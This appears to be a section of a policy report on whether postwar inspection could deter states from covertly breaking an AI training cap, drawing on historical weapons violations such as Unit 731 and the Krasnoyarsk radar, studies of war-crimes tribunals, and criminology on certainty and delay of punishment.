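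None of these four histories includes the inspection of a victor, but that is weak evidence of what a victor would do, since no treaty required one to submit. The closest thing to a commitment was a sentence in the Treaty of Versailles that presented Germany's disarmament as a way to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", which would have included the winners. The general limitation never happened. German officials cited its absence whenever they wanted the terms relaxed, and in 1933 Hitler's government withdrew from the conference that was supposed to negotiate it.

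## Case histories: violators who were exposed at little cost

A country can lose a war, let in investigators and still face little punishment for what they find. Within two years of Japan's surrender in 1945, American officials had learned about its biological weapons programme, one of the cruellest weapons programmes of the war, and they then helped to keep it secret. A leader who knew this history might expect inspectors to discover a forbidden training run but doubt that the penalty, *F* in the model of the leader's choice, would be large.

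### Immunity for Unit 731

Unit 731 was the Japanese army's biological warfare organisation, headquartered at Pingfan, near Harbin in occupied north-eastern China. From 1932 to 1945 the army doctor Ishii Shiro led a programme that infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and cholera and dissected people alive. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) gives an estimate of 3,000 victims of these dissections. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi) documents 850 deaths up to 1943 from Japanese military records. Japan had signed but not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans biological warfare.

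Ishii's men demolished Pingfan at the end of the war, but the Americans who occupied Japan still learned what had been done there. According to Reed, lawyers preparing the Tokyo war crimes trial took detailed statements from scientists who had worked at Pingfan, and in 1946 the Soviet prosecutor gave his American counterpart the main evidence, but none of this material reached the court.

American intelligence officers wanted the results of the experiments. China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead* quotes an American report's conclusion that the value of the data would "far outweigh the value accruing from 'war crimes' prosecution". Ishii had offered the Americans much more information if they gave him and his colleagues written immunity. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but American documents support its account of the bargain.

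Two of those documents, which Tsuneishi found in the US National Archives in 2005, are July 1947 memoranda by Charles Willoughby, the occupation's head of intelligence. Willoughby reported spending up to 200,000 yen on cash payments, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills for the Japanese scientists, which he called "a mere pittance" for twenty years of research. He complained that new budget limits would make it harder to get the scientists to talk. Because he was defending his budget, he was a poor judge of what the data were worth, but the bargain required only that his superiors believed him.

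Ishii never stood trial and died at home in 1959. *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records* (Drea, Bradsher and colleagues, 2006), written for an American government working group, says that he "apparently" escaped prosecution in exchange for his data, which is slightly more cautious wording than Reed's. It also reports that Allied courts tried 5,700 people from Japan, Taiwan and Korea for conventional war crimes, convicted about 4,300 and sentenced almost 1,000 to death. Allied courts therefore imposed serious penalties on thousands of people who, unlike Ishii, had nothing the Allies wanted.

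Members of the programme who fell into Soviet hands did worse. In December 1949 a court in Khabarovsk tried twelve Japanese, six of them from Unit 731, for biological warfare crimes and sentenced them to between two and 25 years. Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, denounced the trial as communist propaganda. Drea and colleagues recount that many people in the West dismissed both the evidence and the verdicts as the product of another Stalinist show trial. The story became widely known only in 1981, when the American journalist John Powell published details from the trial transcript. B. V. A. Röling, the last surviving judge from the Tokyo tribunal, then complained that the American government had kept the crimes secret from his court.

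In this case, a rival power gave the first public account, which was largely true. Neutral governments might similarly dismiss an American finding about a Chinese training run, or a Chinese finding about an American one, especially just after a war between the two countries. A finding from an inspectorate that neither country controlled would be harder to dismiss.

### Alsos and the recruitment of German scientists

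The Alsos mission, an American-led team, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind the American one. In April 1945 the mission reached an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. It removed the uranium and detained the leading physicists. Britain held ten of them in a country house for six months, secretly recorded their conversations and then let them go home.

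No treaty forbade Germany from studying nuclear fission, so there was no violation to punish, but the case helps show the investigators' motives. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, also wanted to keep German materials and expertise away from the Soviet Union. In March 1945, American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, before Soviet troops could reach it.

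German rocket engineers had more to offer because they were well ahead of the Americans. Through its Paperclip programme, the United States brought over more than 1,500 German and Austrian specialists, including Wernher von Braun, the technical leader of the V-2 missile. Concentration-camp prisoners had built the V-2 in underground tunnels, in conditions that killed thousands of them. American officials played down some of the recruits' Nazi pasts to get them into the country. The Soviet Union moved more than two thousand German specialists east in October 1946, many of them against their will.

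The victors let the physicists go home and gave the rocket engineers jobs, evidently caring more about what these men knew than about what they had done.

### Would inspectors destroy a captured model?

Nobody has yet captured a forbidden AI model, so we can only infer from cases like these what the inspecting side would do with one. They suggest that it would be more tempted to keep the model the further ahead it was of anything the inspectors already had.

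An AI cap would tend to widen that gap. Willoughby described the Japanese report on human experiments as the only information of its kind in the world, which was much of its appeal. A state that had obeyed the cap would likewise have no system comparable to the cheater's, so it would gain more from taking that system the more faithfully it had complied.

Keeping the model might not break the agreement, because the cap in the opening example applies only to training, and a government that copies an enemy's finished weights hasn't trained a model. The agreement would need to forbid owning or running any model trained above the cap, whoever trained it. Even then, nobody could easily prove that a model was gone, because an official who deletes it in front of witnesses may already have copied it. Destroying a factory is easier to verify because others can photograph the ruins.

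Fear of a misaligned system would give the victor a reason to destroy the model. The Americans had no similar reason to destroy Ishii's data, which was safe to store. Some officials would still want a copy of the model for safety research, and others would argue that a rival might already have one. American officials would have recognized the second argument in 1947, when Washington and Moscow were competing for the same scientists. Based on this record, a victor inspecting alone would probably keep a copy. This would be harder if neutral inspectors were present from the start and could report what they saw.

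A leader who expects such a bargain has less to fear from inspection. Suppose inspectors would find the violation nine times in ten, but in half of those cases the victor would take the model and suppress the finding. The chance of a usable finding falls to 45 per cent. On a scale where victory is worth 100, if cheating adds 10 percentage points to the chance of victory, the penalty needed to deter it rises from about 40 to about 79. If the victor would suppress eight findings in ten, the penalty needed rises to about 198.

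The leader might also see cheating as personal protection in case of defeat. Ishii traded his data for immunity from prosecution, and a defeated head of government could try to make a similar trade with a covertly developed AI model when the inspectors arrived.

Immunity can still be useful because inspectors often depend on insiders, and a smaller penalty can deter violations that are more likely to be proved. Sparing the scientists could strengthen deterrence if their testimony exposed the state and its leaders to punishment. The bargain with Unit 731 did the opposite, because the Americans got the data and hid the crime. A treaty could offer immunity only to witnesses who give their evidence to the whole inspectorate and surrender every copy of the model they know about. It could also bar governments from hiring them for similar work.

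### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but secretly expanded its own programme in breach of it. The convention had no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of precedents for AI agreements, attributes the convention's failure to detect the programme to this lack of verification and to overreliance on states' own reports. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The United States asked about it the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat.

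Detailed evidence from a senior insider arrived only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been breaking the convention for fourteen years and employed tens of thousands of people. The long delay fits poorly with the earlier calculation that a hundred informed staff, deciding independently, would probably produce at least one witness. With a thousand, exposure would have been almost certain. But secrecy kept many workers from knowing the programme's purpose, and fear of the security services kept others quiet. A country at war could easily create the same secrecy and fear.

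Britain and the United States mostly raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they had other arms agreements to complete with him and did not want to weaken him at home. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The visits petered out within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed. Roberts describes these trilateral talks as an attempt to secure full Russian compliance, and he was still recording doubts about it in 2001.

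Russia faced no economic sanctions for the programme. Western governments instead helped pay its former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that other countries would not hire them. A victorious state might treat an enemy's AI researchers generously for the same reason, even if it did not want to use their model.

The violation also did not lead to a stronger convention. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal companies' secrets. AI laboratories would have the same objection, and exposing one large violation would not necessarily overcome it.

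### Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran

Investigators exposed Iraq's violation of the Geneva Protocol while it was still going on. Iraq had joined the protocol in 1931, but in 1983 its forces began using mustard gas heavily against Iran. In March 1984, specialists sent to Iran by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the use of mustard gas and of tabun, a nerve agent. The United States restored full diplomatic relations with Baghdad that November. The Security Council condemned chemical warfare but did not blame Iraq by name until 1986.

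Iraq continued to use chemical weapons until the war ended in August 1988. That March, its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with them and killed thousands of civilians. Some governments made the ingredients harder for Iraq to buy by restricting exports, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for the attacks.

Late discovery cannot explain the mild response, because the investigators reported more than four years before the fighting ended. A better explanation is that many governments, including the United States, did not want Iran to win. A belligerent that broke an AI cap might be treated just as gently if its friends feared its defeat more than they feared its new system. Faster detection would not solve that problem, so the objection about weak penalties applies to wartime violations in general, not only to those discovered late.

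### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States eventually got its way over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because radars elsewhere could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In July 1983, American intelligence found a very large radar under construction more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, pointing north-east across Soviet territory. According to Koch and colleagues, work had probably begun in 1981 or 1982.

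The Soviet government had not expected to hide the radar, since one of its buildings would stand 270 feet high. Former Soviet officials say that permafrost would have made a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, difficult and expensive to build on. They expected Washington to notice the radar quickly and accept it as a minor technical violation. Near-certain detection did not deter them because they expected few consequences.

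For several years Soviet diplomats claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that its construction contradicted the ABM Treaty. Moscow also proposed a series of trades, offering to stop building if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and England, or to remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty. In September 1988 Gorbachev suggested turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. Washington kept insisting that the radar come down.

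The American position was less strict than it sounded. The Reagan administration had no specific response to the radar, and Koch and colleagues found no evidence that it considered economic sanctions. In March 1987 Reagan said that compliance with old agreements was essential for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing.

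A more specific threat emerged in 1988, when the administration considered declaring a "material breach", a legal step that could have let the United States end the ABM Treaty. Powell told Reagan that his advisers were split (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). In July, Moscow offered to dismantle the radar while still denying that it broke the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that news of the debate in Washington had prompted the offer. After talks in Geneva failed at the end of August, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*), but Reagan never declared the breach.

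Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally in September 1989, six years after its discovery. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Demolition was under way by early 1991. A year later the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained into a furniture factory.

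#### Why this violation ended differently

Koch and colleagues credit the radar's removal mostly to American persistence, and partly to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military. The treaty also had only two parties. America's allies were not convinced that the radar was such a serious threat, and Koch and colleagues doubt that the allies would have demanded its removal for six years if they had been parties too. It also helped that both governments knew exactly what had to be removed and that American satellites could observe the removal.

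Two other differences make the case less encouraging for postwar inspection. The radar never went into operation, so dismantling it removed everything Moscow had hoped to gain. Dismantling was what Iklé calls a restorative measure, and it was enough because the violation was discovered in time. A model that had already helped to win a battle would have delivered its benefit before inspectors arrived. The United States also had no use for a half-built Soviet radar, so it had no reason to drop its demand in exchange for the technology.

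An AI cap between the United States and China could reproduce some of the favourable conditions. It would have two main parties, and an illegal data centre would be about as conspicuous as a radar. Years of pressure might persuade a government to dismantle an illegal data centre, but would be much less effective at getting it to delete a model's weights, because nobody outside could confirm the deletion.

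### States, leaders and scientists

The table lists the consequences for states, leaders and individuals separately. It includes only those that followed from the programme itself, not the wider consequences of defeat.

| Case | Dates of the activity | Exposure | Cost to the state | Cost to leaders | Cost to scientists and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 731 | 1932–1945 | To American officials by 1947, at a Soviet trial in 1949, widely in 1981 | None | None | Immunity from the United States; prison for twelve men in Soviet hands |
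| German nuclear research | 1939–1945 | 1944–1945 | Loss of materials and equipment | None | Six months' detention for ten physicists |
| Soviet biological weapons after the convention | 1975–1992 | 1989–1992 | A few years of foreign visits | None | None; some received Western research money |
| Iraqi chemical attacks | 1983–1988 | 1984 | Restrictions on chemical imports | One execution, in 2010 | Prison for a foreign supplier |
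| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early 1980s–1989 | 1983 | Loss of the radar | None | None |

The Soviet state, not the leaders who had approved the radar, bore the consequences of the violation at Krasnoyarsk. The Politburo approved it under Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982. Shevardnadze said Gorbachev's government had taken four years to learn the truth, which Koch and colleagues find unbelievable. Still, a new government could admit the violation more easily because it had not started it. This helps inspectors after a war, but a leader has little reason to forgo a forbidden training run if a successor will face the consequences.

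Iraq is the only one of these cases in which a senior official was executed for the violation. In January 2010 Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin, days after a court sentenced him to death for the attack on Halabja almost 22 years earlier. He would probably never have faced trial if the United States had not invaded in 2003 for other reasons. Few leaders in 1988 could have foreseen this and been deterred by it.

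Lower-level participants can be easier to hold accountable, especially if they live or travel abroad. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the businessman Frans van Anraat to fifteen years in prison for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. Even a Paperclip recruit could eventually lose his protection. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed V-2 production and later worked on American space rockets, left the United States in 1984 and gave up his citizenship after the Justice Department investigated his role in using forced labour.

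Van Anraat had sold a commodity, and no government needed him enough to protect him. The lead scientist on a covert AI project might expect a job offer from the victor, like the one von Braun received. A chip smuggler or the manager of a hidden data centre would be easier to replace and could not expect one. A secret training run needs both kinds of people, so a credible threat to prosecute the replaceable ones might obstruct it even if the chief scientist felt safe.

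## Statistical studies: whether delayed punishment restrains leaders and offenders

Ali Hassan al-Majid was executed almost 22 years after Halabja. A single case like his cannot show whether the prospect of late punishment changes what leaders do, because leaders who held back never come to trial. Statistical studies can compare leaders who held back with those who did not. For limits on AI, the closest measured evidence concerns war crimes tribunals, which also judge leaders for wartime decisions, usually after the fighting has ended.

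Dancy (2024) describes three camps in the debate over what these tribunals achieve. Some scholars think international criminal law deters at least some atrocities, others think it very unlikely to deter any, and a third group thinks it may increase violence. Postwar inspection of AI work could also have any of these effects.

### Civilian killings and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can prosecute genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed since July 2002. It has no police and relies on governments to arrest suspects. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tested whether the court makes governments kill fewer civilians. For 101 countries that had fought at least one civil war since 1945, they used a dataset built from media reports to count the civilians government forces deliberately killed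 each year from 1989 to 2011.

Governments that had joined the court killed about 47 per cent fewer civilians than comparable governments that had not. One more investigation or similar step by the prosecutor each year, sustained for three years, was associated with a 43 per cent drop in killings. Each step in bringing a country's own criminal law into line with the court's was associated with a 39 per cent drop.

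These are large effects for a court that had indicted only about 35 people and convicted its first defendant just as the study period ended. Jo and Simmons explain them partly by "social deterrence", the informal penalties for breaking a rule that other people care about. In countries that had joined the court, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer deaths, while elsewhere there was almost no association. Foreign aid showed a similar pattern. If this explanation is right, a government risks losing aid and facing protest at home while it is still in power, in addition to any trial in The Hague.

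The main weakness is that governments choose whether to join the court. A government that has already decided to stop killing civilians has little to fear from the court, so its change in behavior may be the reason it joins, not the result of joining. Jo and Simmons control for factors such as democracy, civil war, killings by rebels, and a country's past use of amnesties and human rights trials. They also match members with similar non-members and still find the effect. They concede that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences.

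Only about one country-year in ten in Jo and Simmons's data contains any recorded killing by a government, and they counted years without a figure as years without killing. Their measure of the prosecutor's activity has the same value for every country in a given year, so other worldwide changes in the 2000s could account for part of that result.

Jo and Simmons's findings for rebel groups are much weaker. They first estimated that one more court action a year would spare about 17 of every 100 civilians whom rebels would otherwise have killed. The political scientist Michael Broache then found duplicate entries in the rebel data. Their correction (Jo and Simmons 2017) reported a marginally significant effect, equivalent to sparing about 11 in 100. In the corrected figures, a country's membership of the court is also associated with about 70 per cent more killing by rebels, the opposite of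 what they had predicted. The error did not affect the results for governments.

### What coup plotters already risk

Ku and Nzelibe (2006), in *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?*, measured the dangers that likely offenders already faced without a tribunal, rather than measuring atrocities. They traced the fates of 785 people who took part in coups or coup plots in Africa between 1955 and 2003, arguing that such people often go on to commit atrocities.

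| Type of event | People | Killed or died in prison | Imprisoned | Exiled or tried in absentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed coup | 279 | 35% | 22% | 5% |
| Plot that the government discovered | 370 | 32% | 24% | 3% |
| Successful coup | 136 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Ku and Nzelibe argue that someone who accepts a one in three chance of death will hardly change course over a small chance of imprisonment by an international court. The tribunal for Rwanda expected to complete 65 to 70 trials, while the Rwandan government had at one point counted 130,000 offenders. The number of trials was therefore about 0.05 per cent of the number of offenders (the article gives 0.005 per cent, apparently by mistake). By comparison, they estimate that an American who commits a violent crime has about a 43 per cent chance of arrest and conviction.

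These figures illustrate the marginal penalty discussed earlier. The table also supports the assumption that a cheater who wins escapes punishment, at least at first, though rivals later killed several of the successful plotters, including Samuel Doe in Liberia and Thomas Sankara in Burkina Faso.

The data are seriously limited as evidence about deterrence, though, because everyone in the sample joined a coup or a plot. Officers who stayed out because of the danger are missing, the same flaw that weakened the four arms control cases. Ku and Nzelibe reply that if harsh punishment worked, coups would be rarer where it was harshest, yet 57 per cent of participants were killed in the coup-prone Democratic Republic of Congo. But frequent coups may make a government harsher. When participants in the same coup or plot met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe also recorded the worst one, which exaggerates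 the risk to each participant.

Ku and Nzelibe don't compare similar leaders with and without a court, so they cannot show that the court makes no difference. Jo and Simmons make that comparison, so their evidence on governments is stronger.

### The tribunal that opened during a war

The UN Security Council set up the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. According to ECFR, a European foreign-policy think tank, it was the first tribunal created during a conflict with the declared aim of deterring crimes in progress. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica.

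The tribunal started slowly. McAllister recounts in *Casting a Shadow over Ongoing Conflicts* that its first indictment was of Dragan Nikolić, a low-level figure at a Bosnian Serb prison camp. It indicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in July 1995, but Serbia did not arrest him until 21 July 2008. Orentlicher (2008) reports that he had been living under a false identity in suburban Belgrade. A commander who watched those thirteen years would have learned that punishment could come very late or never.

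McAllister (2020), in *Deterring Wartime Atrocities*, finds that wartime tribunals are most likely to deter when three conditions hold together: the tribunal has secured the support it needs to prosecute, the armed group relies on liberal constituencies for backing, and the group is centralised. She studies how armed groups behaved under one tribunal, so the tribunal's existence alone cannot explain why some groups responded and others did not. The small number of cases makes it hard to tell whether the three conditions aid deterrence or are just features that the responsive groups happened to share.

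A covert training run would usually meet the condition about structure, because a head of government who forbids a run of that size can probably prevent it, whereas a militia leader may be unable to stop his men from killing. The other two conditions are doubtful. A government might worry about how its democratic allies would react, but less so if it could fight without their weapons. The support that inspectors need would depend heavily on how the war ended.

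### When expected punishment keeps a leader fighting

Punishment after a war could also make the war longer. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared the fates of leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes after defeat. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely both to lose power and to be exiled, imprisoned or killed after either a moderate or a disastrous defeat. Settling on slightly bad terms would not protect them from this punishment, so they had reason to gamble on victory. Goemans found that wars in which a mixed regime was losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

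In *War and Punishment*, Goemans expects democracies and autocracies, unlike mixed regimes, to prefer leaving a war they are not winning. Democracies do so because their voters want them to, and autocracies do so to avoid being overthrown by internal enemies. He defines mixed regimes as those that contain several competing groups but exclude much of the population from power. The United States does not fit that description, and China is closer to his autocracies. If he is right, a losing leader in either country may be less inclined to gamble than the theory discussed earlier implies.

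A postwar inspection could put democratic leaders and dictators in the position that Goemans describes for leaders of mixed regimes, if those who had ordered a forbidden training run faced prosecution after even a modest defeat. His evidence does not establish how strong the effect would be, because regimes differ in many ways besides their leaders' fates, and some of those differences could also lengthen wars.

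Chiozza and Goemans extend the argument to the start of conflicts. Leaders who expect to leave office through a regular process such as an election have much to lose from fighting, while those who expect a coup or revolution have little to lose and much to gain.

#### Exile after Pinochet

Foreign exile used to offer beaten leaders a way out, which Krcmaric (2018) calls a "golden parachute" in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi also had offers of sanctuary in 2011, but he faced an ICC arrest warrant, and he fought in Libya until he died.

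*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014) used the arrest of the former Chilean ruler Augusto Pinochet in London in October 1998 to test whether the threat of prosecution explains such differences. No country had previously arrested a former foreign leader for international crimes, and other leaders could not easily have foreseen it. Krcmaric followed every country's leaders from 1960 to 2010 and recorded who went into exile each year. He called a leader culpable if, under that leader, the state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 non-combatants in a sustained campaign.

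Before 1998, culpable leaders were about as likely to go into exile as others, but from 1998 they were about seven times less likely. The estimate is imprecise, as the standard error implies that being culpable cut the odds of exile by between 35 and 98 per cent. In the same study, civil wars from 1998 lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power, which was not the case before. These figures come from an early draft of the research.

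Comparing culpable leaders with others is a strength, because anything that made exile less attractive to all leaders would not produce a gap between the two groups. But if the Pinochet arrest persuaded more cautious leaders to avoid atrocities, those who still committed them after 1998 would be an unusually stubborn group. Part of the change could then reflect their stubbornness rather than fear of prosecution. In his 2020 book *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution both discourages some leaders from atrocities and traps those who commit them anyway.

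Outsiders cannot easily fix this by promising safety. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Western governments that had helped arrange the deal later pressed Nigeria to hand him over, and President George W. Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until it did. Nigeria complied in 2006, and a UN-backed court sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison. A leader offered immunity for disclosing a secret AI system would have good reason to doubt the offer.

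#### Responsibility and the end of civil wars

Alyssa Prorok studied leaders responsible for a war itself, whether or not they had committed atrocities. In a random sample of civil wars worldwide between 1980 and 2010, she found that wars under such leaders were less likely to end and less likely to produce concessions. When they did end, an extreme outcome was more likely. She also found that responsible leaders who did badly in the war were more likely to be punished than leaders who were not responsible for it.

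*Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) suggests that settlements become easier once new leaders take over. Its example is Colombia's peace process with the FARC rebels, which began in 2012, shortly after two leaders who had not been responsible for the war came to power. This result may overstate the role of fear of punishment, because new leaders often arrive when a war is already going badly, and exhaustion would also push them towards a deal.

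Prorok's 2017 study of the ICC, published in *International Organization*, covers civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. She found that the court's active involvement made a conflict less likely to end, but mainly where leaders faced little danger of punishment at home. Courts tend to intervene in the most intractable wars, so a simple comparison would make them look harmful even if they had no effect. The result held when she tried to correct for this, and it fits Ku and Nzelibe's view that a foreign penalty matters less to someone who already expects a domestic one.

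The court could be too weak to deter crimes yet strong enough to prolong wars, though Jo and Simmons complain that critics who claim both are inconsistent. A leader considering a crime weighs the penalty against everything the crime might bring. Once the crime has been committed, it cannot be undone, and even a modest penalty can tip the leader's choice between settling and fighting on.

The model of the leader's choice can illustrate this second stage. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a leader, total defeat is worth nothing, and the terms on offer are worth 40. The leader can accept the terms or fight until one side wins outright. Ignoring the losses from further fighting, a leader who has kept to the AI cap should refuse only if the chance of victory is above 40 per cent. Suppose instead that the leader has cheated, the penalty is 40, and inspectors would get in with probability 0.7 and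 then prove the violation with probability 0.9. The expected penalty for settling is about 25, which reduces the value of the terms to about 15. If total defeat would bring no further penalty, the leader should fight on with any chance of victory above about 15 per cent. If the penalty would also follow total defeat, the threshold is about 32 per cent.

Inspection might therefore prolong the wars in which it fails to deter. *Trials and Errors* (Snyder and Vinjamuri 2004) argues for amnesties for a similar reason, and reports that credible amnesties curbed abuses even in hard cases such as El Salvador and Mozambique. But leaders who expected an amnesty, like the immunity given to Unit 731, would have less to fear from breaking the cap. A penalty aimed at the leader who ordered the run would at least leave a successor free to settle, and Prorok thinks peace is most likely under such a successor.

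### Certainty, severity and speed in ordinary crime

Criminologists have much more data on punishment than researchers who study tribunals, and research on the ICC has drawn on their work. *The ICC and the Prevention of Atrocities* (Buitelaar, 2015), for example, uses criminology and psychology to examine how the court might deter atrocities. Since the eighteenth century, theorists have held that a punishment deters more if it is certain, severe and quick.

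The evidence is strongest for the certainty of punishment. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the chance of being caught deters much more reliably than the length of the sentence. Jo and Simmons cite studies with similar findings. More police and wider use of mobile phones reduced crime by making arrest more likely. In a large study of developing countries, higher conviction rates tended to reduce crime even after controlling for the death penalty.

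The effect of a punishment's speed is harder to isolate, because slow punishments are often unlikely too, as with capital punishment in the United States. In work that Ku and Nzelibe discuss, Katz, Levitt and Shustorovich reported that only 2 per cent of prisoners on death row were executed in 1997, and even they had waited a long time. They doubted that fear of execution would drive a rational criminal's decisions, but their figures don't separate the effect of the long wait from that of the low odds.

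Judges in Hawaii's HOPE programme promptly jailed offenders on probation for a few days whenever they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomised trial with about 500 people in Honolulu, police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group within a year, compared with 47 per cent of the comparison group. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other states found no significant reduction in arrests. HOPE also made punishment more certain, so the Honolulu result cannot be attributed to speed alone.

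Studies that vary the delay before punishment have found that it has little effect on offending. In 2001 Nagin and Greg Pogarsky asked students whether they would drive home after drinking, and varied how likely, severe and quick the punishment would be. Certainty had the strongest effect, and they detected no effect from speed. Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler ran a field experiment with speed cameras in the Czech Republic that randomly assigned drivers to receive their tickets quickly or late. Drivers slowed down by about the same amount after getting a ticket, however long it had taken to arrive. But late tickets made them less likely to pay on time.

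A laboratory experiment by Johannes Buckenmaier, Eugen Dimant and colleagues, published in 2021, is closer to postwar inspection because it separated the wait to learn whether one will be punished from the wait for the punishment itself. Cheating was lowest when the news and the punishment both came immediately and when both came as late as possible. A leader with sealed logs would face the late version. Long suspense may be unpleasant enough to deter, but people playing for small sums in a laboratory are a poor guide to how a government at war would respond to it.

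None of these experiments tested delays of several years. The Czech study measured the effect of receiving a late ticket rather than of expecting one, because drivers did not know when choosing their speed that a ticket would be late. The research provides no good estimate of how much leaders discount a distant penalty. If the discount rate were a steady 10 per cent a year, a penalty three years away would keep 75 per cent of its weight, and one thirteen years away, like Karadžić's arrest, would keep 29 per cent.

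### From atrocities to training runs

Jo and Simmons's estimate for governments would probably overstate deterrence if applied directly to AI. A massacre leaves bodies, survivors and families who may press for justice for decades, whereas a forbidden training run has no victims until somebody uses the model, and few people need to know its purpose. Inspectors would therefore have fewer witnesses, and governments would face less of the social pressure that Jo and Simmons consider so important.

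The military stakes also suggest a smaller effect for covert AI development. Governments can often stop killing civilians without losing a war, and some fight better for it. Giving up an AI system that might bring victory would be a much greater sacrifice. The countries that responded most to the ICC were also those that relied on foreign aid, whereas the United States, China, Russia and India have never joined the court. The reduction in killings that Jo and Simmons found, roughly half, is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much the prospect of inspection would reduce violations by a great power that thinks AI could decide the war.

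AI inspection has a few advantages over ICC prosecution. The ICC has to build a case from scattered testimony, while AI inspectors could start with a register of chips and dated logs, if states had prepared them. A leader also controls a large training run more closely than an army controls its soldiers, so a decision to comply is easier to carry out. These advantages could partly offset the shortage of witnesses, but only for a country whose records survive.

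The finding that guilty leaders avoid giving up power is probably the one that best applies to covert AI development, because it requires only a leader who expects to be worse off after a settlement. The size of the effect is less certain. Everybody knew that Gaddafi was a wanted man, whereas a leader with a secret model might prefer to settle quickly, destroy the logs and hope to avoid detection. Sanctions on the whole country would also give the leader less personal reason to fight on than a prison sentence would. On the other hand, a secret system that raised the chance of victory would make continuing the war more attractive, which the atrocities in Krcmaric's data rarely did.

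Criminology's result on the certainty of punishment should also apply, at least to violations that offer a modest military gain. States designing an inspection would do better to protect records and secure access than to threaten an enormous penalty that nobody expects to face. The weak results on delay are much less reassuring. A late speeding ticket is as valid as a prompt one, and the driver cannot abolish the camera before it arrives. A government with three years before the inspectors return can destroy logs, scatter its staff or win the war.

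## Military evidence: whether covert AI could decide a war

Inspectors can do less about victory than about the other escapes. How often a cheater would win depends on *a*, the amount by which covert AI development raises the chance of victory. In the model of the leader's choice, a larger *a* required a far heavier penalty. Nobody knows the real value of *a*. No war between comparable powers has yet set an advanced AI system against a much weaker one, so the evidence comes from strategic argument, tests of AI hacking, a few exercises with officials and lawmakers, and the history of an earlier secret weapon.

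### Superweapons and hacking tests

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think advanced AI could produce "superweapons" that give a state one of two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the deterrents too. AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers precisely enough for a first strike to destroy them, or improve missile defences enough to stop any surviving missiles.

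Their argument depends more on the speed of research than on any one weapon. They imagine an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a human, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take one year. A side that achieved this early in a long war might have time to turn the results into weapons, and *a* could then approach its maximum, which is 50 percentage points in an evenly balanced war.

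But Hendrycks and his co-authors do not show that any of these weapons would work. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the American government look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which suggests that nobody had yet found a convincing one.

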